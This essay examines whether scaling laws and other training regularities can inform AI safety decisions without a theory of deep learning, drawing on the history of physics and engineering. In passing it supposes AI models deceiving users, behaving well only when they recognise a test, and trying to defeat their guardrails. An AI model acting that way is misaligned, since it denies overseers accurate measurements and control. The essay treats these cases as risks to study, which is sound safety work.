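# Using empirical regularities of AI training to guide safety decisions before a mature theory of deep learning

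## Training regularities, mature theory and the question between them

A training regularity is a pattern in how neural networks train or behave that recurs reliably enough to be used for prediction. Neural networks are the programs behind current AI systems, and engineers rely on many such patterns to build them. They can forecast roughly how well a larger network will predict text before training it. They expect some abilities to appear before others. They have also learned, mostly from failures, that further training may undo a safeguard.

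No theory yet derives these patterns from more basic principles or predicts where they stop holding. Developers and governments still have to decide which systems to build, release or hold back. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) point out in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* that risk assessments already determine whether systems costing billions of dollars are deployed. How much such decisions can rest on the patterns alone is disputed.

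### How developers train a model

A neural network consists of layers of simple units, and each connection between units has a numerical strength, called a weight or parameter. A large model has hundreds of billions of weights. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), training algorithms adjust the connections when the model makes mistakes, and the model's abilities come from that process rather than from written instructions.

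Four ingredients define the process, on the account that Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) give in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*: an architecture (the arrangement of the units), a dataset, a loss (a number that measures how badly the network does on the data) and a learning rule. In its simplest form the rule is

$$\theta^{(t+1)} = \theta^{(t)} - \eta \nabla L(\theta^{(t)})$$

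where $\theta$ stands for all the parameters and $L$ for the loss. The gradient $\nabla L$ records how the loss would change if each parameter moved slightly, so each step shifts every parameter a little in the direction that lowers the loss. The learning rate $\eta$ sets the size of the step. None of this is secret, and researchers can record every weight at every moment of training. The obstacle to a theory, Simon and colleagues argue, is complexity: a vast number of interacting quantities, and data that nobody has managed to characterise simply.

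A language model's loss measures its errors in predicting text. Developers split text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model assigns a probability to each candidate for the next token. The loss is the average of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one quarter would have a loss of about 1.39, and raising that probability to one half would lower the loss to about 0.69. Researchers are most interested in the test loss, which they compute on text outside the training data.

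Compute is the amount of calculation that training takes. A standard approximation, which appears in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026), is $C \approx 6NT$, where $N$ is the number of parameters and $T$ is the number of tokens the model processes. A model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion training tokens would need about $6 \times 10^{24}$ operations. The formula suits networks that use all their parameters on every token, which some current designs do not.

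Training comes in phases. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token across a huge, varied body of text. Fine-tuning trains the model further on a smaller, chosen dataset, such as instructions paired with good answers. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The score may come from human preferences (reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF) or from an automatic check, such as whether a piece of code passes its tests. Post-training means all training after pretraining. Since early 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, gains in capability have come increasingly from post-training and from extra compute at the time of use, and less from size alone. This shift matters here because the best-measured regularities concern pretraining.

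### What alignment asks for

Bengio and colleagues define alignment as creating or modifying AI so that it meets intended behaviour, goals and values, and note that current work tends to concentrate on behaviour. Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, instead require that an AI system be *trying* to do what a human wants. A system that behaved as intended in every test while aiming at something else would count as aligned if judged by its behaviour, but not under this second definition. Below, misalignment means a model's pursuit of behaviour that its developers did not intend and would not accept.

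A low loss does not show that a model is aligned. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues explain that many different parameter settings can fit the training data equally well, and networks that match on that data may compute their answers differently and so behave differently on new inputs. They compare AI development to industrial chemistry, where engineers control the ingredients and conditions to get the product they want. AI developers can similarly aim for a particular test loss, but unlike chemical engineers, they do not know beforehand the exact properties and abilities of the resulting model. Fine-tuning and RLHF narrow the range of possible behaviours by changing the data the model learns from, but they affect the model's internal workings only indirectly.

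### Three kinds of regularity

The best-known regularity is the scaling law, a fitted formula that relates a model's loss or another quantity to its size, data or compute, usually as a power law. Simon and colleagues describe the final test loss within a family of architectures as following a predictable curve in just those three variables. Under a pure power law, every tenfold increase in compute multiplies the loss by the same factor. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, report that laboratories use such curves to plan training runs and to notice early when a run is going wrong.

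Researchers do not know why the loss falls as a power law, or why it does so with the exponents they observe. Simon and colleagues list several candidate explanations and conclude that no framework can robustly derive the exponents in advance across realistic settings. A scaling law is thus a phenomenological law, meaning a quantitative relation that researchers fit to observations and use for prediction without deriving it from an underlying mechanism.

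Regularities about fine-tuning are usually looser. For example, safety fine-tuning, which teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, is brittle. Biderman and colleagues cite experiments in which further fine-tuning on harmless data was enough to weaken it. This finding has no equation, but it still supports the rule of thumb that developers should retest a model's safeguards after fine-tuning it, even for an innocent purpose.

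In staged development, a model acquires abilities or internal structures in distinct steps during training. Standard small language models first learn which token tends to follow which, then longer fixed sequences, and only later a more general skill called induction. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues cite several studies that found this order. Induction depends on components called induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what came after it. If an unusual surname has followed "Dr" once in a document, an induction head helps the model produce that surname the next time "Dr" appears. Induction heads form abruptly, early in training, so researchers who hope to watch a model develop and step in before an unwanted ability arrives often cite them as an example.

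A scaling law gives a number, the finding about safety fine-tuning gives a warning, and a sequence of stages gives an order of events. Any of these might change what a careful developer does. They fail in different ways, so evidence that one is reliable does not carry over to the others.

### What a mature theory would be

A mature theory here means a first-principles account that derives the regularities of training and identifies where they stop holding. Simon and colleagues believe that such a theory, which they call learning mechanics, is emerging, and they set seven requirements for it.

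Simon and colleagues want the theory to be *fundamental*, starting from a description of the training process itself and eventually explaining any assumptions it borrows. It should be *mathematical*, making unambiguous quantitative statements, and *predictive*, so that simple, repeatable measurements confirm those statements. It should be *comprehensive*, covering the training process, the network's internal representations and its final weights in one picture, but it need not describe everything, since a map as detailed as the world would be useless. They also want it to be *intuitive*, preferring simple insight to technical difficulty, and *useful* to engineers, and the uses they name include rigorous foundations for AI safety work. Finally, it should be *humble*, meaning solid in what it describes and explicit about what it cannot describe. Every branch of physics breaks down outside some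 regime, and physicists teach those limits along with the science.

Scaling laws already meet part of this list fairly well, since they are mathematical and predictive and engineers use them. They are not fundamental enough, and largely for that reason they also fall short on humility. Someone who has fitted a curve knows the range of its data but can't tell from the curve where the trend will bend beyond that range. For safety, this may be the most important difference between a phenomenological law and a theory.

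Present practice is a long way from the seven requirements. Neural networks "are still trained using methods discovered largely through trial and error", Simon and colleagues write, and theory plays little part in daily work. Imbue, the company where the paper's lead author works, describes current practice more bluntly in its announcement, as intuition, folklore, trial and error, and increasing scale. People who want to build a theory have some motive to call the current state primitive, but they have at least as strong a motive to advertise what theory has already achieved, and the achievements they name are modest. One is a method for choosing training settings, such as the learning rate, on a small model and carrying them over to a large one. Others are some improved learning rules and techniques for tracing a model's behaviour back to its training data. Simon and colleagues call these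 "local theories" of small parts of the whole. Some middle ground between pure curve-fitting and a mature theory is therefore already in use.

### The weak claim and the strong claim

Waiting for a mature theory has consequences. Simon and colleagues hope that the field can solve their list of open problems, which includes deriving the scaling exponents, within the next decade. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, governments that act on thin evidence may take ineffective or harmful measures, while those that wait for conclusive evidence may leave societies exposed. Testing finished models does not resolve this dilemma, because performance on tests before release does not reliably predict usefulness or risk after release. Regularities are attractive partly because they provide another source of evidence, some of it available before a model exists.

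The weaker of two claims about training regularities is that they can inform some safety decisions. This is worth arguing about only if it means that a developer who knew a regularity would make different and better decisions than one who did not. Biderman and colleagues want a full scientific theory and hold that a predictor that explains nothing is no substitute, but they also support the weaker claim by arguing that partial abilities are useful before the theory is complete. They argue that a reliable prediction lets developers avoid a failed run, and that a timely intervention can stop a harmful behaviour from taking hold.

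The strong claim is that regularities can stand in for theory in *all* safety decisions. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues consider a similar claim as an objection to their own view, under the heading "Empiricism is Enough". The objection is that machine learning reached its present abilities with essentially no theoretical understanding of how a network's structure governs its behaviour on new inputs, so perhaps the empirical methods of alignment will also keep working. They reject this, as do others.

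The weak claim can be true even if the strong one is false, and a lot of the disagreement about whether the field "needs theory" may come from some people defending the weak claim while others attack the strong one.

### Five premises

Suppose a developer has trained five models of increasing size and measured how often each one deceives a user in a set of staged tasks. The rates lie close to a smooth curve. The developer must now decide whether to train a model ten times larger than the biggest one, and proposes to decide by extending the curve to that size. This reasoning depends on five assumptions.

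1. The regularities predict. Fitting a curve to five known points is easy, and many curves will do it. The test is whether the curve gives the sixth point before anyone has measured it. Cases from physics and engineering show what prediction without explanation has achieved elsewhere, and the record of scaling laws for training loss shows what it has achieved in AI.

2. They cover the behaviour that matters. The developer cares about deception, and a dependable forecast of the loss would help only if deception followed the loss in some known way. Four topics bear on this premise: the step from loss to behaviour, the rules of thumb about fine-tuning, development in stages, and attempts to forecast misbehaviour from samples.

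3. They hold where the decisions are taken. A regularity has a measured range, meaning the model sizes, training methods, behaviours and settings over which researchers actually observed it. A model ten times larger lies outside that range, so the developer's forecast is an extrapolation. Whether critical decisions typically fall outside the measured range gets separate treatment, because it decides how often this problem arises.

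4. They survive a model that reacts to being measured. A sufficiently capable model might recognise the staged tasks as tests and behave well for that reason. The measured rate of deception would then fall while the rate in ordinary use stayed where it was. Researchers call the ability to tell a test from real use evaluation awareness, and it is one source of reactivity, a change in the thing measured that the measurement itself causes. Bengio and colleagues judge that evaluation awareness has already confounded some existing evaluations. How far the damage extends to regularities is the subject of the section on models that respond to being measured.

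5. They are precise enough. Say the forecast is that the larger model will deceive users in somewhere between one conversation in a thousand and one in a million. That could be ample for deciding how many testers to hire and useless for deciding whether to give the model control of a power grid. Each decision has its own required reliability, the accuracy that a prediction must reach before the decision may rest on it, and the section on how reliable a prediction each safety decision needs compares decisions on this score.

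The five premises have to hold together for the same decision. The weak claim needs only one such decision, but the strong claim fails if there is even one decision for which a premise is false and a theory would have done better. A theory might do no better when a model conceals its behaviour, or might not be precise enough for the decision, so what a mature theory would add is a separate question.

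## Laws in physics that predicted before they were explained

Physicists have often relied on formulas that they could not explain. Kepler forecast the positions of planets decades before Newton explained their orbits, and Balmer's formula for the light of hydrogen went unexplained for 28 years. The Titius–Bode rule for the distances of the planets also made two celebrated correct predictions, but most astronomers now regard it as a coincidence or something close to one. If people at the time could have told the good formulas from the bad one, AI developers today may be able to tell which training regularities will predict reliably.

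### Boyle's law and its neighbours

In 1662 Robert Boyle published measurements of air that he had trapped in a glass tube and squeezed with mercury. At a fixed temperature, the pressure $p$ multiplied by the volume $V$ stayed nearly constant:

$$pV = k$$

In Boyle's best-known table, the air filled 48 units of the tube under about 29.1 inches of mercury. At 12 units, Boyle's law predicts 116.5 inches, and he measured about 117.6. He could predict new measurements to about 1% without an established account of what air is made of, so his law is phenomenological in the same sense as a neural scaling law.

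A coincidence can fit the data as well as a law does, but nothing causes the pattern to continue, so there is no reason to expect the next case to follow it. A fundamental law is meant to hold for everything of the kind it describes, and physicists derive narrower laws from it.

An effective theory leaves out detail on purpose, and a deeper theory gives the size of the resulting error. Newton's mechanics is now understood as an effective theory. According to special relativity, its errors grow roughly with the square of the ratio of an object's speed to the speed of light, so for a planet moving at 30 kilometres per second they are around one part in a hundred million.

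In a semi-empirical model, theory suggests the form of the equation and data supply the constants. Johannes van der Waals proposed one for gases in 1873. For one mole of gas (a fixed, very large number of molecules) at temperature $T$, it is

$$\left(p + \frac{a}{V^2}\right)(V - b) = RT$$

where $R$ is a universal constant, $a$ allows for the attraction between molecules and $b$ for the room they take up. Experimenters fit $a$ and $b$ separately for each gas. With both set to zero and the temperature held fixed, the equation reduces to Boyle's law.

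The $b$ term, which represents the space the molecules need, shows why Boyle's law fails at high pressure. At room temperature and one atmosphere, a mole of nitrogen fills about 24 litres, while $b$ is only about 0.039 litres. At a thousand atmospheres, Boyle's law predicts a volume of 0.024 litres, which is less than $b$. The real volume is roughly twice the prediction. The equation $pV = k$ does not indicate this limit, which experimenters found in the nineteenth century by raising the pressure.

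In *Do the Laws of Physics State the Facts?*, an essay in her book *How the Laws of Physics Lie* (1983), Nancy Cartwright denies that a fundamental law deserves more trust than a fitted one. She argues that most explanatory laws hold only if other things are equal and are false when read literally. Newton's law of gravitation gives the force between two masses, but two bodies that also carry electric charge do not move as that law alone implies. A phenomenological law, such as the decay rate of a radioactive isotope, at least describes what the material does.

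One can accept part of this without going as far as Cartwright. Hitchcock and Woodward (2003), in *Explanatory Generalizations, Part II*, defend deep explanations but concede that in biology and the social sciences, simple fitted relations are often more accurate within their own domain than deeper theories. An early theory of deep learning could likewise predict a model's loss less accurately than a fitted curve.

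### Prediction and intervention

James Woodward, in *Explanation and Invariance in the Special Sciences* (2000) and *Making Things Happen* (2003), proposes a different test, which is whether a relation is invariant under intervention. An intervention is a change to one quantity, made from outside, that can affect a second quantity only through the first. Boyle intervened on the pressure when he poured in more mercury. A relation is invariant if it holds under some range of such changes. It may hold within a domain and fail outside it. Hitchcock and Woodward point out that the van der Waals equation holds under a wider range of interventions than the simple gas law, so they count it as the deeper explanation.

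They also describe an equation that relates a plant's height to the water and fertiliser it receives. It may work well for a gardener who varies the weekly amounts, but it fails if she gives the plant the whole season's water on the last day, because the total is the same and the equation has no variable for timing.

A regularity can be useful for forecasting even if it breaks when someone intervenes. A falling barometer is a good sign of a storm, but pushing the needle down will not bring rain. A developer who wants to predict how a planned training run will turn out may need only a regularity of this kind, but one who changes the training data to make a model safer needs a regularity that still holds after the change.

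### Kepler and the transit of 1631

Johannes Kepler extracted his three laws from Tycho Brahe's measurements of the planets. A planet moves on an ellipse with the Sun at one focus. The line from the Sun to the planet sweeps out equal areas in equal times. And if $T$ is the orbital period in years and $a$ the average distance from the Sun in astronomical units (the Earth's distance), then

$$T^2 = a^3$$

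Kepler found that the square of a planet's orbital period is proportional to the cube of its average distance from the Sun. Mars, at 1.524 times Earth's distance, should therefore take 1.88 years to orbit the Sun, and it does. Kepler speculated about a force from the Sun, but Newton was the first to derive Kepler's laws from a general theory of motion and gravitation, in 1687.

Kepler published tables of planetary motion in 1627. *Written on Mercury's transit of 1631*, a page from the French institute for celestial mechanics (IMCCE), describes how astronomers were then warned in 1629 that Mercury would cross the face of the Sun on 7 November 1631 and Venus on 6 December. Nobody had recorded such a crossing before.

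Kepler died in 1630. The following year Pierre Gassendi, a priest and astronomer, projected an image of the Sun about 20 centimetres across onto a screen in a dark room in Paris. According to Observatoire de la Côte d'Azur's *P. Gassendi and the Mercury transit of 1631*, he started watching two days early because he knew the predictions were uncertain, but bad weather spoiled both days. On 7 November he saw a small dark spot. Cambridge University Press' *Observing transits of Mercury from 1631 to now* (2019) describes how he first took it for a sunspot because he expected Mercury to be much bigger, and changed his mind only when it moved too fast and along the wrong path for a sunspot.

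According to the observatory, Mercury was nearly five hours ahead of the time Kepler predicted. A transit like this one lasts a little over five hours, so an observer who relied on his prediction might have seen only the end of it.

The philosopher of science George Smith (2014), in *Philosophy 167*, a lecture course at Tufts University, gives Kepler's error as 13 arcminutes of longitude, less than half the Sun's apparent width. Mercury covered that distance in a little over two hours, so the two accounts must use different measures of the error. Kepler had the right day on either figure, while the competing tables of Longomontanus and Lansberge were off by more than four degrees and more than one degree, respectively.

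Smith reports that nearly all serious astronomers used the ellipse after Gassendi published his observation. But almost none adopted the equal-areas law, and most used a different geometrical device to calculate the planet's speed. They accepted about as much as they thought the observation supported.

The laws also did not predict the sizes of planets. Smith says that astronomers expected Mercury's disc to be about two arcminutes wide, but it was about 20 arcseconds, a sixth of that. The small size surprised Gassendi, and he nearly missed the observation because of it, even though the prediction of Mercury's position was good.

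Kepler's prediction for Venus was less successful. According to IMCCE's page, the conjunction came nine hours after the time he had given, during the European night, and no European recorded the transit. Kepler had also predicted no further transit of Venus until 1761, because he believed they recurred about every 120 years. IMCCE's *Information sheet n° 20a* recounts that Jeremiah Horrocks, a young English astronomer, predicted a transit for 4 December 1639 and saw it.

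Kepler's own tables had contained that transit. Gingerich (2005), in *Credentialing Kepler*, explains that Kepler had worked out day-by-day positions only as far as 1636 and so never drew attention to it. His laws were sound here, and the mistake came from a rule of thumb he had added to them.

### Balmer's formula for hydrogen

Hot hydrogen gives off light at a few sharp wavelengths, called lines. By the 1880s Anders Ångström had measured four of them very exactly, and nobody knew why they fell where they did. In 1885 Johann Balmer, a Swiss schoolteacher, found that one constant and a series of whole numbers reproduced all four:

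$$\lambda = h\,\frac{n^2}{n^2 - 4}, \qquad h = 364.56 \text{ nm}, \qquad n = 3, 4, 5, \ldots$$

The largest deviation from Ångström's values was one part in 40,000, which Balmer thought was probably within the error of the measurements.

Balmer's formula gave a fifth line, at $n = 7$, that he did not know of. He supposed that the conditions in the gas were unfavourable or that his formula did not apply generally. His colleague Hagenbach then told him that Vogel and Huggins had already measured this line and several more in the violet and ultraviolet, some of them in the light of white stars. So by Balmer's own account, the formula predicted these lines only in the sense that he had not used their measurements to derive it, which is the sense that matters for testing a fit.

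| $n$ | Balmer's formula (nm) | Measured by 1885 (nm) | Modern value (nm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 656.21 | 656.21 | 656.28 |
| 4 | 486.08 | 486.07 | 486.14 |
| 5 | 434.00 | 434.01 | 434.05 |
| 6 | 410.13 | 410.12 | 410.17 |
| 7 | 396.97 | 396.9 | 397.01 |
| 8 | 388.86 | 388.7 | 388.91 |
| 9 | 383.50 | 383.4 | 383.54 |

The first four measurements are Ångström's and the others are Vogel's. Balmer noticed that the newer values all fell slightly below his formula, which might have suggested that it was starting to fail. The modern values all lie above the formula by about one part in nine thousand. Raising the constant from 364.56 to 364.60 makes the formula match all seven to within five parts in a million. Most of the apparent drift in 1885 therefore came from measurement error.

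Balmer also tried to extend the formula by replacing the 4 with $k^2$, so that $k = 2$ gave the known lines and other whole numbers might give new families of lines. For $k = 3$, the formula predicted a first line at 833 nanometres. He knew of no spectrum with any line from this family and guessed that such lines would need quite different temperatures and pressures.

Johannes Rydberg's more general formula of 1888 implies that $h$, the constant in Balmer's formula, grows in proportion to $k^2$ and so differs between families of hydrogen lines. The first line for $k = 3$ is at 1,875 nanometres, in the infrared. Balmer took $h$ to be a fixed number because all his data had $k = 2$. Similarly, anyone who fits a scaling law while keeping the training method unchanged risks mistaking a quantity that depends on the method for a constant.

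In 1913, Niels Bohr derived Balmer's formula from a model of the atom that used Planck's constant. According to the Linda Hall Library, this explained why the formula worked.

### The Titius–Bode rule

Johann Titius published his rule in 1766 and Johann Bode popularised it from 1772. In astronomical units, a planet's distance from the Sun is

$$a = 0.4 + 0.3 \times 2^m, \qquad m = 0, 1, 2, \ldots$$

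Mercury has to be handled separately, with the second term left out.

| Body | Found | Rule | Actual | Error of the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury | ancient | 0.4 | 0.39 | +3% |
| Venus | ancient | 0.7 | 0.72 | −3% |
| Earth | | 1.0 | 1.00 | 0% |
| Mars | ancient | 1.6 | 1.52 | +5% |
| Ceres | 1801 | 2.8 | 2.77 | +1% |
| Jupiter | ancient | 5.2 | 5.20 | 0% |
| Saturn | ancient | 10.0 | 9.58 | +4% |
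| Uranus | 1781 | 19.6 | 19.2 | +2% |
| Neptune | 1846 | 38.8 | 30.1 | +29% |

Few people took the Titius–Bode rule seriously until 1781, when William Herschel discovered Uranus at almost exactly the distance given by the rule's next term. Bode then urged astronomers to look for a planet in the gap at 2.8 astronomical units, and in 1801 Ceres was found there. The rule was widely accepted for the next 45 years.

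The Titius–Bode rule failed for Neptune, placing it nearly nine astronomical units too far from the Sun. Urbain Le Verrier used Newton's theory to calculate the planet's position in the sky from irregularities in the motion of Uranus, and Johann Galle found it within one degree of that position on the night he received Le Verrier's letter.

The fit may not have been entirely a coincidence. Simulations suggest that stable planetary systems tend to end up with fairly regular spacing, so a rule of this general sort might often fit. That would explain the good fit without making these particular numbers a law.

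Some astronomers tried to rescue the idea with more flexible formulas. In 1913 Mary Blagg fitted a version with four constants for each system, plus a shared correction curve that she drew from the data. For Uranus she had only four moons to fit. Forty years later Archie Roy noted that six bodies discovered since then agreed closely with her formula. But four of them shared positions with bodies already known in 1913, and its predictions for the other two were off by about 6%.

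### Could contemporaries have told them apart?

Imagine an astronomer in 1801 and a spectroscopist in 1885, each wondering how far to trust a formula that nobody could explain.

An astronomer who judged the Titius–Bode rule by counting its correct predictions would have been misled. Since 1772 it had correctly predicted the distances of two newly discovered bodies, Uranus and Ceres, and had not failed. She could have asked how likely each match was by chance. The rule's distances roughly double from one to the next, so a planet placed at random between two of them (with all ratios equally likely) would fall within 2% of one about one time in seventeen. Uranus was therefore mild evidence. Ceres was weaker evidence than it looked, because it belongs to a broad belt of asteroids, and the first four found there range from 2.36 to 2.77 astronomical units from the Sun. For the five hydrogen lines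 that Balmer had not used, the same rough calculation puts the odds of a chance match below one in a million.

Counting constants also favours Balmer, who fitted one constant to four spectral lines, while Titius used three numbers and an exception for Mercury to fit six planets. The advantage is smaller than it looks, because Balmer says he arrived at his formula gradually, and the count leaves out the forms he tried and discarded. Hitchcock and Woodward show that even a perfect fit can mean little, using an altered version of Galileo's law of falling bodies that gives the right answer at any chosen list of heights and the wrong one everywhere in between.

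Comparing each formula's misfit with the measurement error would have been far more useful. Balmer's formula agreed with the best measurements to within about their error. The Titius–Bode rule was 5% off for Mars when Titius published it, and astronomers already knew the planets' relative distances much better than that from Kepler's third law. A careful reader in 1772 could have seen that the rule was at best approximate. A misfit larger than the measurement error shows that a formula leaves something out, but it doesn't prove that the formula is a coincidence, since Boyle's law and Kepler's laws are also approximate.

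Woodward's test was hard to apply to either formula, because nobody could move a planet, and in 1885 nobody knew what $n$ stood for or how to change it. People could still check the formulas in new settings. Balmer's lines appeared in the light of white stars as well as in the laboratory. Jupiter's four large moons, known since 1610, do not follow the Titius–Bode rule. In 1787, before Ceres was found, Johann Wurm proposed a modified version of the rule meant to include the moons of Jupiter and Saturn.

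So a sceptical contemporary could have trusted Balmer's formula much more than the Titius–Bode rule before there was a theory to explain it, mainly because it was precise and had succeeded in a new setting. This favours using unexplained regularities, but four famous cases are a poor guide to how often fitted formulas succeed in general. Textbooks include Kepler's laws and Balmer's formula because they were right, the Titius–Bode rule is remembered largely as a warning, and there is no list of the fitted formulas that failed and were forgotten.

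It was much harder to see in advance where a good formula would stop working. Experimenters learned the limit of Boyle's law by compressing gases further, and astronomers learned the limit of Kepler's laws when Jupiter and Saturn, which pull on each other, strayed from their expected paths. Balmer calculated lines up to $n = 17$ and wrote that only observation could show whether other relations might gradually replace his formula there. The formula continued to hold as $n$ increased, but it failed when he changed $k$, which he had thought a natural generalisation. His mistake did no harm, and neither did Kepler's five-hour error, but the builders of steam engines, who also worked ahead of theory, had more to lose when they went past a limit.

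## Engineering rules that ran ahead of theory

In December 2017 Ali Rahimi, accepting an award for an older paper he wrote with Ben Recht, told a leading machine learning conference that the field had become alchemy. According to Windows on Theory's *Looking for car keys under the streetlight* (2018), he complained that researchers relied on more and more tricks that worked well but that few people understood. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, called the comparison insulting and wrong in *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*. He argued that engineers have almost always built things before theory explained them: telescopes came before the theory of optics, steam engines before thermodynamics and aeroplanes before aerodynamics. Blaming engineers for the gap, he wrote, was "like criticizing James Watt for not being Carnot or Helmholtz". He said that theorists prefer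 simple phenomena and take up a complicated one only once it matters in practice, and that researchers had once abandoned neural networks for more than ten years because nobody could guarantee that training them would converge.

Rahimi and LeCun were closer than their exchange suggests, because neither wanted engineers to stop and wait for a theory. In *Response to Yann LeCun*, Rahimi wrote that mathematics for its own sake would not help, and that he wanted simple experiments and simple theorems that newcomers could follow. In *An Addendum to Alchemy* (2017), he and Recht prioritized better experiments over more theory and called "because it worked" a justification of last resort.

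LeCun's examples concern invention, and using a telescope without a theory of optics is harmless. The more relevant history for safety is what happened to people who used machines before theory could explain them. They depended on engineering rules of thumb, which are procedures or limits that engineers follow because they have worked before, without deriving them from theory. Many of these rules set a safety margin, a deliberate gap between the expected load and the load at which failure is expected.

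A safety margin protects only against the loads the designer considered. Thomas Telford tested the iron chains for his Menai suspension bridge in Wales in the 1820s. According to *Suspension Bridges*, he kept the load to two-thirds of what would permanently stretch the chains and one-third of what would break them. But he paid too little attention to how the light roadway would behave in the wind, a problem that stronger chains could not fix.

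### Steam boilers

On Good Friday 1817, the boiler of a steam packet burst just after the vessel left Foundry Bridge in Norwich. The accident involved 22 people. A local newspaper, quoted in *The Beginnings of a New Technology*, wrote that the vessel "was literally blown to atoms". Eleven people died, according to Hansard, Parliament's record of debates.

Members of Parliament disagreed about the cause. In Hansard's account of 8 May, Charles Harvey blamed the cast iron in the boiler, while another member, Curwen, blamed gross neglect of the safety valve, the weighted lid that should lift to release steam when the pressure gets too high. The Commons set up a committee, and Partington (1822) printed an abstract of its evidence in *An historical and descriptive account of the steam engine*. Both men were right, because one of the boiler's wrought-iron ends had been replaced with cast iron and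 the valve had been overloaded.

The engineers who testified disagreed about what boilers should be made of. Several preferred wrought iron because it tears when it fails, while cast iron bursts like a shell. Arthur Woolf, who held a patent on a cast-iron boiler, thought cast iron safer because he could make it much stronger. Andrew Vivian, who ran engines in the Cornish mines, knew of no accident with high-pressure steam and cast iron, but he knew of a wrought-iron boiler that had killed three men at low pressure. Nobody had a theory that could settle the question. The committee followed the majority and chose wrought iron or copper.

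Its other proposed remedies were just as practical. An engineer should inspect and test every boiler before a boat carried passengers. Each boiler should have two safety valves, one of them out of the engine-man's reach. The valves should open at no more than a third of the pressure the boiler had withstood in the test, and no more than a sixth of the pressure it was calculated to withstand. So a boiler whose valves opened at 50 pounds per square inch needed to pass a test at 150 or more and have a calculated strength of at least 300. Anyone who put extra weight on a valve would pay a penalty.

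A bill on these lines had its first reading on 7 July. The next day, Hansard records, the House put off further consideration for three months, which usually meant dropping a bill. Something similar happened in the United States. Invention and Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion* describes a city panel that could not work out why boilers exploded but still recommended regular testing and two valves, one of them locked. The state legislature ignored the panel. By 1838 exploding engines on steamboats had killed more than two thousand Americans, according to *Exploding Steamboats, Senate Debates, and Technical Reports*. Engineers had good rules well before they had a good explanation for the explosions, and much of what went wrong was that nobody enforced the rules.

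Thermodynamics came later. Sadi Carnot published his analysis of heat engines in 1824, and Rudolf Clausius and William Thomson gave the subject its modern form around 1850. They explained how much useful work an engine could get from a given amount of heat, but not when a riveted plate would give way, which is a question about materials.

In *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety* (2025), Jesse Hoogland uses Norwich as a parallel for AI. Hoogland works on singular learning theory, a mathematical account of how models learn. He compares safety valves to the guardrails around AI systems, pressure tests to evaluations of dangerous capabilities, and the switch to wrought iron to building models that are easier to interpret. He says the committee also asked for long-term theoretical research, much as the British government now does for AI. But the resolutions that Partington printed contain no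 such request, and they describe the means of preventing accidents as "simple and easy", so the history supports rules of thumb more than Hoogland's version does.

His claim that high-pressure engines were too valuable to give up is better supported. John Taylor, a manufacturer, testified that an average Cornish engine raised about 20 million pounds of water by one foot for each bushel of coal, while the best high-pressure engines raised 43 to 45 million. Given those gains, engineers were always going to move to more extreme conditions, where they had less experience with their old rules.

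The parallel is weak in two places. First, most of the danger in a boiler comes from one quantity, pressure, which a cheap device can measure and cap. Nobody has found such a quantity for a language model. Second, the people running a boiler were the ones who tried to get around its safety valve. One engineer told the committee about a man who sat on a valve to get a fast start, and the boiler blew up. At a sugar works in London, someone had doubled the weight on the valve from 45 to 90 pounds, and the pressure gauge was plugged. A locked valve was a reasonable answer to a careless workman. A capable AI system that wanted to get past its guardrails would be a different sort of problem, because the source of the danger would also be trying to defeat the safeguard.

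### Suspension bridges

John Roebling, who designed the Brooklyn Bridge, began by studying how earlier suspension bridges had failed. He saw wind as the greatest danger to them, so he stiffened his decks with trusses (deep frameworks of beams) and added diagonal cables. His approach worked so well that later engineers stopped worrying about wind. They dropped the diagonal cables and made the decks lighter, shallower and narrower.

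Suspension bridge designers also had the deflection theory, which accounts for how the cables change shape under load. It let them calculate that a long bridge needed little extra stiffness to carry traffic. Leon Moisseiff relied on it for the Tacoma Narrows Bridge in Washington State. According to Engineers Ireland's *A cautionary tale*, he replaced the 25-foot trusses in Clark Eldridge's earlier design with plate girders 8 feet deep, which made the bridge much cheaper.

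The resulting bridge at Tacoma was very different from anything engineers had built before. Brady's *The 30 year failure cycle* compares it with the George Washington Bridge of 1931, whose deck weighed 31,000 pounds per foot. The Tacoma deck weighed less than 6,000 pounds per foot. Tacoma's main span was 72 times as long as its deck was wide, more than twice the ratio of the George Washington Bridge.

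There were warnings before the Tacoma Narrows Bridge collapsed. Wind had caused small undulations in the Golden Gate Bridge and much more dangerous ones in the Thousand Islands Bridge. *Tacoma Narrows Bridge history*, published by Washington State's transport department (WSDOT), recounts that engineers at Tacoma heard in 1939 of waves in the deck of the Bronx-Whitestone Bridge, and saw their own deck bounce from the first week of May 1940. The bridge opened on 1 July. On 7 November, in a 42-mile-per-hour wind, a band holding one of the main cables slipped and the deck began to twist. The twisting changed the airflow in a way that reinforced the next twist, and the motion grew until the bridge broke up. Engineers call this torsional flutter and, according to WSDOT, still argue over the details.

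According to WSDOT, Moisseiff's design "fully met the requirements of accepted theory at the time", which makes the case hard to use as an argument for theory. The deflection theory was correct about traffic, but designers who trusted it removed stiffness that had also protected bridges from wind. Roebling's cruder rule, to make the deck heavy and stiff, would have saved the bridge. Engineers who have studied Eldridge's original design believe a bridge built to it would still be standing.

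In a 1977 study of 143 structural accidents, which Brady quotes at length, Paul Sibly and A. C. Walker found the same pattern in other bridges. They singled out the Dee Bridge (1847), the Tay Bridge (1879), the Quebec Bridge (1907), Tacoma Narrows and a group of steel box-girder bridges around 1970. In each case the designers used an accepted method. Some factor that had hardly mattered in the early, small examples came to matter more as the bridges grew, until it brought one down. Meanwhile engineers had forgotten why the method worked and where its limits were.

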